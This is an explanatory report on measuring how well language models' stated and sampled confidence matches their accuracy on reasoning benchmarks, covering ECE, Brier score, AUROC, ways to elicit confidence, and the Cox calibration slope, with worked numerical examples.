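# Calibration of language-model confidence on reasoning tasks and the slope test of its sensitivity

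## What calibrated and sensitive confidence means

Calibration is the match between how sure a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. The idea comes from statistics, where Glenn Brier proposed a score for probabilistic weather forecasts in 1950. For a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, the forecast is how likely its own answer is to be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that even when two models both get 90% of questions right, a model that has low confidence in its mistakes is more useful than one that has the same confidence in every answer.

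*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. There are 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. Suppose a model skips the word "two", counts only 48 cookies and answers 3. The user asks how sure it is, and the model writes 90%.

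Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so one problem cannot show whether the model's 90% confidence on Beth's cookies was a fault. A model whose 90% answers are right nine times in ten still gets one in ten wrong, and this could be one of those. Lane (2025) explains in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a single answer can match its confidence perfectly only if the confidence is 0 or 1, whereas ten answers at 0.7 match theirs perfectly if seven are right.

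### Four properties that come apart

Confidence here means a number from 0 to 1 that represents the model's probability that its answer is correct. The model may write the number when asked (stated confidence), or an evaluator may compute it from how much repeated answers to the same question agree (sampled confidence). Such a number may not behave like a probability. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Only one option could be right, so the ratings should have added up to 100%, but when the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total ranged from roughly 198% to 315%.

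Confidence is calibrated if, among the answers that carry confidence c, a share c is correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as a conditional probability:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Overconfidence is the amount by which mean confidence exceeds accuracy, and underconfidence is the amount by which it falls short. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, OpenAI's model stated a confidence of about 98 out of 100 and was right about 82% of the time, so it was overconfident by 16 points. Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, found underconfidence in three small models that choose moves in the video game Doom. Their mean confidence was between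 0.31 and 0.42, and their accuracy was about 0.6.

A model that states 95% confidence in every answer and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the 5% that are wrong. Real models also state nearly constant confidence, though they are less well calibrated. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to guess an author's age. The stated confidence of one of them, DeepSeek V4, averaged 88.0 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 5.2 points. Three others, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong. These figures should not be assumed to hold for arithmetic, since text perhaps contains little evidence of its author's age. However, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) had already found a similarly narrow range, with models mostly stating multiples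 of five between 80% and 100%, whatever the question.

The constant model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A model that attaches 60% to every correct answer and 50% to every wrong one would have perfect discrimination, since a user who noticed the pattern could discard every mistake. But it would be very poorly calibrated, because all of its 60% answers are right and none of its 50% answers are. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give a similar example with 100% on correct answers and 99% on wrong ones. They argue that a user needs both properties, because bad calibration leads the user to misread the score, and without discrimination the score doesn't help the user tell correct answers from wrong ones.

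Confidence can also be sensitive but poorly calibrated on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, and assign a probability to each. The probabilities were much too high, but they tended to be higher for the conjectures the model resolved than for those it didn't.

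Sensitivity, the main subject of this report, is how much confidence changes when the chance of being correct changes. It is easy to confuse with discrimination, but a model can have one without the other. The 60-and-50 model's ranking is flawless, yet its confidence changes by only 10 points when the outcome goes from certain failure to certain success. Confidence is under-sensitive if it changes less than the chance of being correct, and over-sensitive if it changes more.

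Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, follow psychology in using "metacognitive sensitivity" for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which this report calls discrimination. Servajean and Servajean use the term the same way, as does Bailo.

### The standard measures and their blind spots

Every common measure needs a confidence cᵢ and a mark yᵢ for each answer, where yᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Most benchmarks already record the mark, so the extra work is small. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

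The reliability diagram is the picture from which most of the numbers derive. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and computes two averages for each bin m, which holds nₘ answers:

conf(m) = (1/nₘ) Σ cᵢ and acc(m) = (1/nₘ) Σ yᵢ, summing over the answers in the bin.

The diagram plots acc(m) against conf(m). Calibrated confidence lies on the diagonal, points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The always-95% model is a single dot on the diagonal. The 60-and-50 model is two dots, one at the bottom and one at the top, joined by an almost vertical line. As Guo and colleagues note, the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a dot for three answers looks the same as a dot for three thousand.

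Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the N answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|.

ECE uses absolute values, so it doesn't show the direction of the error. A model that is 10 points overconfident everywhere and one that is 10 points underconfident everywhere both score 0.10, though their users need opposite warnings. ECE also depends on the number of bins. If the 60-and-50 model, which reports 60% confidence when right and 50% when wrong, gets 80 of 100 questions right, its ECE is 0.42 with ten equal bins because the two confidence values fall in separate bins. With five bins, both values fall in the same bin, the errors partly cancel, and the ECE drops to 0.22.

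The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. However, the score alone doesn't show why a forecaster did badly. *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper on training models to reason with better-calibrated confidence, notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Calibration is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution, which lowers the score, is how far accuracy at each confidence level spreads around the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. A middling Brier score can therefore come from badly scaled confidence, uninformative confidence or hard questions.

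AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Draw one correct answer and one wrong answer at random:

AUROC = P(c of the correct answer > c of the wrong one) + ½ P(the two are equal).

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often someone would win a bet that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to a coin flip, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so lowering them all by 30 points doesn't change it.

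The table gives these measures for four invented models, each of which answers 100 questions and gets 80 right.

| Pattern of confidence | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 60% when right, 50% when wrong | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.178 | 1.00 |
| 100% when right, 99% when wrong | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.196 | 1.00 |
| 90% on fifty questions (45 right), 70% on the other fifty (35 right) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.66 |

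The model that attaches 80% to every answer scores better on ECE and Brier score than both of the models that rank their answers perfectly. This is strange if the aim is to catch mistakes, because relabelling the second model's 60% as 100% and its 50% as 0% would make its confidence a perfect guide to which answers are right, whereas no relabelling of a constant could separate right answers from wrong ones.

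ECE and AUROC also rank models and methods differently in experiments. Among the Doom-playing models that Bailo tested, five had nearly equal accuracy (0.54 to 0.60) but AUROC from 0.60 to 0.89, and the two with the lowest ECE ranked in the middle on AUROC. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared ways of estimating confidence for models that write out long chains of reasoning, and the method with the best AUROC did not have the best ECE.

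AUROC can mislead in two further ways. First, it depends on how good the model is at the task itself. Servajean and Servajean warn that two models may differ in AUROC only because they differ in ability. Second, a benchmark can produce a respectable AUROC just by mixing easy and hard questions. When Bailo recomputed AUROC within each kind of game situation, the model that scored 0.89 overall dropped to 0.52, which is chance level. Its confidence was high in the kinds of situation it handled well and low in those it handled badly, but it did not separate right answers from wrong ones within any one kind.

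### The questions

Researchers test models' confidence in their reasoning on a handful of public question sets, which differ in the kinds of errors a model can make and in how often a random guess is correct.

GSM8K represents arithmetic word problems like the one about Beth's cookies. It has about 8,500 problems, each needing two to eight steps of elementary calculation. The answers are numbers, so guessing almost never works. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors that invalidate them. Even this small share matters once a model gets nearly everything else right, because some of its confident answers will then be marked wrong due to errors in the answer key.

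For logical reasoning, a common source is the analytical section of the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). *AR-LSAT* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) collects 2,046 such questions from exams held between 1991 and 2016. In one of them, the test-taker must pick a possible order for five students performing in a recital. Ginny must perform earlier than Fernando, Kevin earlier than both Hakim and Juanita, and Hakim directly before or after Fernando. The order Kevin, Ginny, Juanita, Fernando, Hakim satisfies all three rules. The order Ginny, Kevin, Hakim, Juanita, Fernando breaks the last rule and gets no credit for satisfying the other two. With five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time.

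Commonsense questions rely on knowledge that people seldom write down. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) has 12,247 questions with five options each. One asks where on a river a person could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day; the answer is a waterfall, and the wrong options include a bridge and a valley. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that don't state the steps needed to answer them. For the question in the title, the reader has to think of comparing Aristotle's lifetime with the date the laptop was invented. People scored 89% on CommonsenseQA and 87% on StrategyQA, so some of what counts as error may be a matter of opinion. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions is right half the time, so a sensible confidence in the chosen answer is rarely below 50%.

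In multi-step, or multi-hop, question answering, a model needs the answer to one factual question to answer the next. HotpotQA, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), contains about 113,000 questions written from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. To find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a model must first identify Thom Yorke and then look up his birthday. MuSiQue, by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), has questions with up to four steps. To say which currency people use where Billy Giles died, a model must work out that he died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling.

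### Why a chain of steps is different

By contrast, Geva and colleagues class "Was Barack Obama born in the United States?" as a single-step question. One stored fact or one sentence from an encyclopedia answers it, so doubt about that fact is also doubt about the answer. The answer to a reasoning question depends on every step behind it, so doubt about any one step is only part of the doubt about the answer.

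Trivedi and colleagues point out that if a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it answers a k-step question correctly with probability at most pᵏ. At p = 0.95, that limit is 90% for two steps, 81% for four and 70% for seven, so a model that is right on 95% of individual steps still gets at least 30% of seven-step questions wrong.

Accuracy on actual chains can be lower or higher than this formula gives. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge a long task required, so they only had to carry it out, and per-step accuracy still fell as the steps accumulated. Models were also more likely to make errors when their context already contained their own earlier errors. Letting the models think at length before answering reduced that second effect. Accuracy can be higher than the formula gives because a model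 may be able to skip steps. Trivedi and colleagues show a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the author of a certain book. Only one person in the supplied paragraphs was known for a satirical novel, so a model could answer without working out who the author was. Where such a shortcut exists, a long question is no harder than its last step, and counting steps overstates the difficulty.

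A model may also fail to notice its error. In the cookie example, the error is in the first line and the later steps are sound. 48 divided by 16 is 3, so checking the final calculation would not reveal the mistake. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) asked models to judge, step by step, records of software agents at work. The models tended to miss factual errors that were small or hidden in long text, and their success at locating the first error fell most on the longest records. Those tasks involved using tools rather than solving school math problems, but the difficulty seems likely to carry over, because confidence in an answer should reflect the weakest step in the reasoning, which may be many lines back. Cobbe and colleagues observed that some solutions reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and a benchmark that marks only the final answer counts those as successes. So do the success rates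 in this report, meaning the share of a model's repeated answers to one question that are correct.

Chains also provide questions whose difficulty varies in a known way, which a test of sensitivity needs. On equal numbers of two-step and seven-step problems, the model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 90% of the short ones and 70% of the long ones. Suppose its confidence is 85% on the short problems and 75% on the long ones, while a second model with the same success rates has confidence of 95% and 65%.

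Both models average 80% confidence and 80% accuracy, so neither is overconfident overall. They also have the same ECE (0.05), Brier score (about 0.153) and AUROC (0.66), so a results table with these columns would not distinguish them. But one model is overconfident on its long answers and underconfident on its short ones, and the other is the reverse. A reliability diagram would show this difference, and the slope of a line through its points would quantify it. Unlike the other measures, the slope shows whether confidence also falls by 20 points when accuracy falls by 20 points.

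## Getting a confidence and a success rate for each question

To fit such a line, an evaluator needs a confidence and a measure of the model's success on each question. It helps to choose the success measure first, because it determines what the confidence should be about.

### Choosing the target

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model gets the problem about Beth's cookies right 6 times in 10. If a user asks how likely the model is to solve the problem, the ideal reply is 60%. But if the user already has one of the model's answers and asks how likely that answer is to be right, the ideal reply is 100% if the answer is 6 cookies, which is correct, and 0% otherwise.

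Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call the match with the success rate "capability calibration" and the match with a single answer "response calibration". They show that the two Brier scores differ by a fixed amount. If μᵢ is the model's chance of success on question i, then on average over the answers it might give:

Brier against single answers = Brier against success rates + (1/N) Σ μᵢ(1 − μᵢ).

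On the cookie problem, a confidence of 0.6 predicts the success rate perfectly, yet it scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on average against single answers. A judge who knew the right answer and gave 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one would score 0 against single answers and 0.24 on average against the success rate. Scoring a confidence against the wrong target therefore penalises it even when it predicts the intended target perfectly.

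The single-answer target is needed for deciding whether to rely on a particular reply, and the success rate for deciding how many attempts to make or which questions to send to a stronger model. The single-answer target needs only one answer and one mark per question, but a confidence can do well on it while ignoring the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of random difficulty with ten answers each. A confidence that depended only on the question's difficulty had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. They then tested ten real methods on factual questions and found that most barely changed the confidence when the meaning of the answer changed. An evaluator can run the same check by swapping in a different answer to the same question.

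A simple way to estimate a success rate is to sample k answers and count the correct ones, but a precise estimate takes many samples. The standard error is √(μ(1 − μ)/k), so for the cookie problem it is 0.15 with ten samples and 0.05 with a hundred. Yang and colleagues used a hundred, for a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points in the worst case. Halving that margin would take nearly 400 samples.

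A question's success rate also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. When Yang and colleagues lowered the temperature of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, from 1 to 0.25, its average success rate on GSM8K stayed at about 96%, but the rank correlation between individual questions' success rates at the two temperatures was only 0.64. Much of the change in ranking was probably among questions the model nearly always solves, but it is still safer to collect confidence and success rates at the same temperature.

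### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence is to ask the model for one. Asking before the model solves the problem suits the success-rate target, because the model has no answer to judge yet. Yang and colleagues give the model the question and ask, "How likely are you to answer the question correctly?" They list ten bands, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1), and tell the model to reason about its uncertainty before writing a probability. The prompt doesn't forbid solving the problem during this reasoning, so an evaluator who wants a forecast made before solving should check some of the replies for solutions.

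Asking for confidence after the model has solved the problem, or in the same reply, suits the single-answer target. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models give an answer with a score from 0 (no belief in the answer) to 10 (full confidence), then divided the score by ten.

Stated confidence works with any model that produces text. The compute it requires depends on how much the model writes before giving the number. Yang and colleagues estimate that, with the prompt that invites reasoning, it takes about as much compute as a full answer.

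The quality of stated confidence varies a lot between models. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.06 against the success rate. With the same prompt, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.41, which is worse than the 0.28 that random numbers between 0 and 1 would have scored. So a poor result for one model is weak evidence against the method.

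Prompt wording also affects stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 models and found that adding criticism or approval to the prompt could raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's token probabilities. The example scores in a prompt also affected which scores the models gave. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore use the same wording for both, because differences in their scores may otherwise come from the prompts.

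### Token probability of the final answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. An evaluator can get a confidence from these probabilities without running the model again, but some commercial services do not return them.

If an answer has several tokens, their probabilities must be combined into one number. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, which is the product of the n probabilities raised to the power 1/n. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses the smallest probability, because one wrong digit makes a numerical answer wrong. The choice matters most when a single digit is in doubt. For example, if a model writes the answer 96 as two tokens with probabilities of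 0.99 and 0.60, the arithmetic mean is 0.80, the geometric mean is 0.77 and the minimum is 0.60.

All three have the same problem, which is that the model has usually stated its answer in its reasoning before it writes the final answer. The token "6" is almost certain after "96 divided by 16 is 6, so the answer is", and so is "3" after "48 divided by 16 is 3, so the answer is". The probability measures whether the answer follows from the text before it, so it can be high even when the answer is wrong.

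Ma and colleagues' figures show that this effect can be nearly complete. If confidence were exactly 1 on every answer, ECE would equal 1 minus accuracy. Qwen3-4B got 70.1% of the problems right on GSMHard, a harder version of GSM8K, so its ECE in that case would be 0.299. The measured ECE of its answer-token probability was 0.298, so the confidence was in effect constant and can't yield a slope.

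Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested the explanation directly on models that answer questions about images. They masked every mention of the final answer in the model's reasoning, recomputed the probability of the same answer, and scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect). The score was 0.14 with the reasoning intact and 0.48 with the answer masked, close to the 0.50 the model scored without any reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. On visual maths problems, random masking did a lot of damage, perhaps because it removed steps the solution needed, so the evidence there is less clear.

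One way round the problem is to average token probabilities over the whole written solution instead of the answer alone. In Ma and colleagues' tests, this lowered ECE for all fifteen combinations of model and dataset. I would be wary of reading much into the absolute values, though, because an average token probability depends largely on the wording.

Llama-3.1-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 on GSM8K but 0.46 on GSMHard, where it got only 35% of the problems right. The close match between its confidence and accuracy on GSM8K, the easier set, may have been partly luck.

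### The probability that the answer is true

An evaluator can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probabilities of the two replies:

P(True) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False")).

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.72 and "False" 0.08, the confidence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. Dividing by the sum excludes the probability given to other words. This method suits the single-answer target. When the target is the success rate, Yang and colleagues show the model only the question, ask whether it can answer correctly, and use the probability of "Yes" as the confidence.

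The reply is a single token, but the model has to process the question and the full solution again. Ma and colleagues avoided this by adding the true-or-false question directly after the solution, while the model's working state was still in memory. This cut the number of tokens to process by 88% and gave a similar ECE. If a model reasons before every reply, even a one-token reply may need as much compute as a full answer.

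P(True) still needs access to token probabilities, and its values can also cluster near 1. For Qwen3-4B on GSMHard, its ECE was 0.285, hardly better than that of the answer-token probability. It improved on the answer-token probability much more for the two Llama models on the same problems, but was still off by 25 to 33 points on average.

### Sampled confidence

Sampled confidence needs only the model's answers. The evaluator asks the same question n times at a temperature above zero, extracts the final answers, merges different forms of the same answer (such as "6" and "six cookies"), and counts how often each answer appears. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) sets out three ways to turn these counts into a confidence.

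Suppose ten attempts at the cookie problem give 6 six times, 3 three times and 12 once. Agreement is the share of samples that match the most common answer:

Agreement = 6/10 = 0.60.

The entropy measure uses all the answers. Entropy is a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and Lyu and colleagues divide it by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers, here three, and subtract the result from 1:

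1 − [−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1)] / ln 3 = 1 − 0.898/1.099 = 0.18.

First-second distance is the share of the most common answer minus the share of the runner-up:

First-second distance = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.30.

The same ten samples thus give a confidence of 60%, 18% or 30%. The table shows how the measures behave for other splits.

| How the ten answers split | Agreement | Entropy measure | First-second distance |
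|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | undefined | 1.00 |
| 9, 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 5, 4, 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When all samples agree, the entropy formula divides zero by zero, so the evaluator has to set the value to 1 by hand. The 5, 4, 1 split has a higher entropy measure than the 5, 5 split, even though it is more spread out, because a third distinct answer also increases the denominator.

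The choice of measure also affects the slope. When only two answers occur, first-second distance changes exactly twice as fast as agreement, so if agreement rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the distance rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Agreement can naturally be read as a probability, since it equals the observed success rate whenever the most common answer is right, but it measures confidence only in that answer. To rate a particular answer, such as the 3 in the example, an evaluator should use the share of samples that match it, which is 0.3.

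Lyu and colleagues compared agreement, entropy and first-second distance on eleven models, including GPT-4 and versions of LLaMA, Mistral and Olmo, and nine reasoning datasets covering maths, multi-hop questions, planning and family relations. They drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4. For GPT-4, the three measures had Brier scores between 0.114 and 0.119, compared with 0.154 for the better form of stated confidence. For Codex, an older OpenAI model, agreement scored 0.151 and the best version of P(True) scored 0.179. Agreement was the best of the three measures for Codex and most of the open models, while entropy and first-second distance did better for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The advantage over other methods is less well established for the open models, because token probability was the only other method tested on them.

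The obvious drawback is the extra compute, because n samples require generating n full solutions. Lyu and colleagues found that three to five samples already helped a lot and that the gains levelled off at 15 to 20. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with 5, 10 and 20 samples, although for gpt-oss-20b on trivia questions more samples made the Brier score slightly worse.

Later results are mixed. Welch and colleagues found that agreement ranked answers to visual maths problems better when the model reasoned first, while token probability ranked them worse. This suggests using agreement for multi-step questions. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family and found that agreement could be misleading on hard questions. On GPQA, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the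 time when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed. In a smaller check with ten samples per question, the figure for Claude Opus 4.7 was 36%. A later section discusses why samples agree on wrong answers.

On multiple-choice questions, a model may favour a letter regardless of which option it labels. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and found that for only 35% of the questions did the content of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stay the same under every order. Shuffling the options between samples would prevent a preference for a letter from being mistaken for confidence. Agreement also cannot fall below 0.25 with four options, whereas it can fall almost to zero on questions with numerical answers.

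### Faults to fix before fitting a line

Rounding stated confidence to the nearest multiple of five is fairly harmless by itself, since it moves a confidence by at most 2.5 points. A model that uses only a few values is a bigger problem. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé found that Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values across an entire set of film-review sentences, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences. A line fitted to such data depends heavily on the minority of answers with other values. An evaluator should count the distinct values, and the share of answers at the most common one, before fitting anything.

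One way to get finer numbers is to ask for them in the prompt. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses a prompt that gives 87, 23, 64 and 91 as examples and asks for small changes in the score when the reasoning changes slightly. Where token probabilities are available, Merdjanovska and colleagues replace each digit of the stated number with the probability-weighted average of the possible digits in that position. Suppose a model writes 95, where the first digit had a probability of 0.8 of being 9 and 0.2 of being 8, and the second had a probability of 0.7 of being 5 and 0.3 of being 0. The confidence becomes 10 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 8) + (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0) = 91.5. On the film reviews, this raised the number of distinct values from 8 to 630. Across their four datasets, however, calibration hardly changed (ECE was 0.235 before and 0.234 after).

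Sampled confidence is coarse for a different reason. With four samples, the share that matches an answer can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the only way to get finer values is to draw more samples.

Missing confidences can distort results more than coarse ones. In Ding's comparison using GPT-4.1 mini, the software could extract a stated confidence for 39 of 50 GPQA questions but only 3 of 50 AIME questions. Dropping the failures would leave mostly GPQA questions, which are easier. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions and 40 of 100 hard ones right, and the evaluator loses the confidence for 10 easy and 60 hard questions at random. Accuracy on the remaining questions is about 75%, compared with 65% on the full set, and only 40 hard questions remain for testing whether confidence falls with difficulty. The evaluator should keep the questions with missing confidences in the data,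 report how many there are at each level of difficulty, and compare methods only on questions where all of them produced a number.

The last fault is using the same samples for both sampled confidence and the success rate. If the most common answer is right, agreement and the success rate are the same number, so the points lie on a perfect line for any model. If a lucky draw gives eight correct cookie answers out of ten instead of six, both numbers rise to 0.8. If the most common answer is wrong, the success rate cannot exceed 1 minus agreement, so higher agreement lowers the maximum possible success rate. To avoid this, an evaluator with 100 samples could use 20 for confidence and the other 80 for the success rate. Marking the majority answer right or wrong does not create the same problem, because the mark comes from the answer key.

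### What to record

The table lists the columns a usable dataset needs and uses the cookie problem as an invented example. The model version is easy to forget. The course participants whose runs Ding analysed had not logged it, so he had to repeat part of the experiment to check that a change of version did not explain the result.

| Column | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Identifier, dataset and a measure of difficulty | Beth's cookies, GSM8K, 3 steps |
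| Model and settings | Exact version, date and temperature | Version name, 5 December 2026, 0.7 |
| Confidence prompt | Full wording, scale, and whether it comes before or after solving | "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?", after |
| Rated answer | The answer that the confidence refers to | 3 |
| Correct | 1 if the rated answer is right, 0 if it is wrong | 0 |
| Raw confidence reply | The model's exact words, including replies without a number | "90%" |
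| Stated confidence | A number from 0 to 1, or blank if the reply has none | 0.90 |
| Token-based confidence | Answer-token probability or P(True), with the formula | 0.99, geometric mean |
| Answer counts for confidence | How often each answer occurs in the first set of samples | 6 (twelve times), 3 (six times), 12 (twice) |
| Sampled confidence | The share of those samples that match the rated answer | 0.30 |
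| Counts for success rate | Correct answers and total in a separate set of samples | 46 of 80 |
| Success rate | The first of those counts divided by the second | 0.575 |

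## Running the slope test

Once every answer has a confidence and a mark, the slope test is an ordinary regression. The statistician David Cox proposed it in his 1958 article "Two further applications of a model for binary regression" to check whether predicted probabilities agreed with yes-or-no outcomes. The test regresses the outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions, ln(c / (1 − c)), and compares the slope with 1.

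Cox presented the slope as a measure of "spread" rather than calibration, as Stevens and Poppe (2020) recount in *Validation of clinical prediction models*. Above 1, the predictions "do not vary enough", and below 1 they "vary too much". Medical researchers later used the slope to check models that predict a patient's risk of disease, and they named it the calibration slope. Stevens and Poppe could not find where the new name came from. They think it misleads people and prefer "Cox slope". Of 33 medical papers from 2016 and 2017 that reported the slope, 17 used no other measure of calibration, although the slope can be 1 even when every prediction is far too high.

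Lane lists the comparison of the slope with 1 as the Cox intercept and slope. Machine-learning researchers fit the same regression as "Platt scaling", usually to correct confidence rather than test it. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted it to stated confidence and found a positive slope in all 22 combinations of model and task. Higher confidence therefore went with higher accuracy, which is a much weaker result than a slope near 1.

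### Correctness on confidence, and confidence on success

The regression can run in either direction. The reliability slope b comes from regressing correctness on confidence:

correctness = a + b × confidence.

The fitted line estimates accuracy at each level of confidence. If confidence is calibrated, accuracy at confidence c is c, so the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A slope above 1 means accuracy changes more than confidence does, so confidence is under-sensitive. A slope below 1 means confidence varies too much.

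The response slope β comes from regressing confidence on the model's success probability for each question:

confidence = α + β × success probability.

The reliability slope shows how much more a user should trust an answer given with 90% confidence than one given with 80%. A researcher who makes problems harder can use the response slope to see whether the model's confidence falls too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the second approach. In its test, LifeEval, a model guesses a person's age at death and states its confidence that the true age falls within a given range. The test then compares that confidence with the actual probability. It is based on the reasoning that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. If confidence falls less than accuracy as the task gets harder, overconfidence must grow.

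The two models' accuracy fell from 90% on two-step problems to 70% on seven-step problems. The model whose confidence fell from 85% to 75% has b = 20/10 = 2 and β = 10/20 = 0.5. The model whose confidence fell from 95% to 65% has b = 20/30 = 0.67 and β = 30/20 = 1.5. For each model, the product of b and β is 1 only because confidence depends solely on problem length.

The general rule follows from the formula for a least-squares slope, which is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the one on the right-hand side. With c for confidence and p for success probability:

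b = Cov(c, p) / Var(c) and β = Cov(c, p) / Var(p).

Multiplying them gives

b × β = Cov(c, p)² / (Var(c) × Var(p)) = r²,

where r is the correlation between confidence and success probability. Since r² is at most 1, the two slopes cannot both exceed 1. They can both be below 1, and they are when confidence varies a lot for reasons that have nothing to do with success.

The formula for b uses p, but the regression uses marks of 0 and 1. On average this makes no difference if the confidence is about the question rather than one particular answer, because each mark is then p plus random noise unrelated to the confidence. If the confidence is about a particular answer, it may be higher when that answer happens to be right, and the product rule can then fail for the marks. An evaluator can restore the rule by averaging the confidence over each question's answers and using success rates instead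 of marks in both regressions.

Calibrated confidence has a response slope below 1 in nearly every realistic case. If confidence is calibrated, the questions with confidence c have an average success probability of c. It follows that Cov(c, p) = Var(c), so b = 1 and

β = Var(c) / Var(p).

The variance of p has two parts, the variance between groups of questions with different confidence and the average variance within those groups:

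Var(p) = Var(c) + E[Var(p | c)].

The last term is zero only if all questions with the same confidence have the same success probability, i.e. if the model's confidence equals its success probability on every question. Otherwise Var(p) is larger than Var(c), and β is below 1.

For example, suppose a model solves 90% of short problems and 70% of long ones, gets equal numbers of both, and misclassifies a quarter of each. It solves 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 85% of the problems it classifies as short and 75% of those it classifies as long. If it reports these two rates as its confidence, it is calibrated and b = 1. But its mean confidence is 82.5% on the problems that are actually short and 77.5% on the long ones. From short to long problems, mean confidence falls by 5 points while the success rate falls by 20, so β = 0.25.

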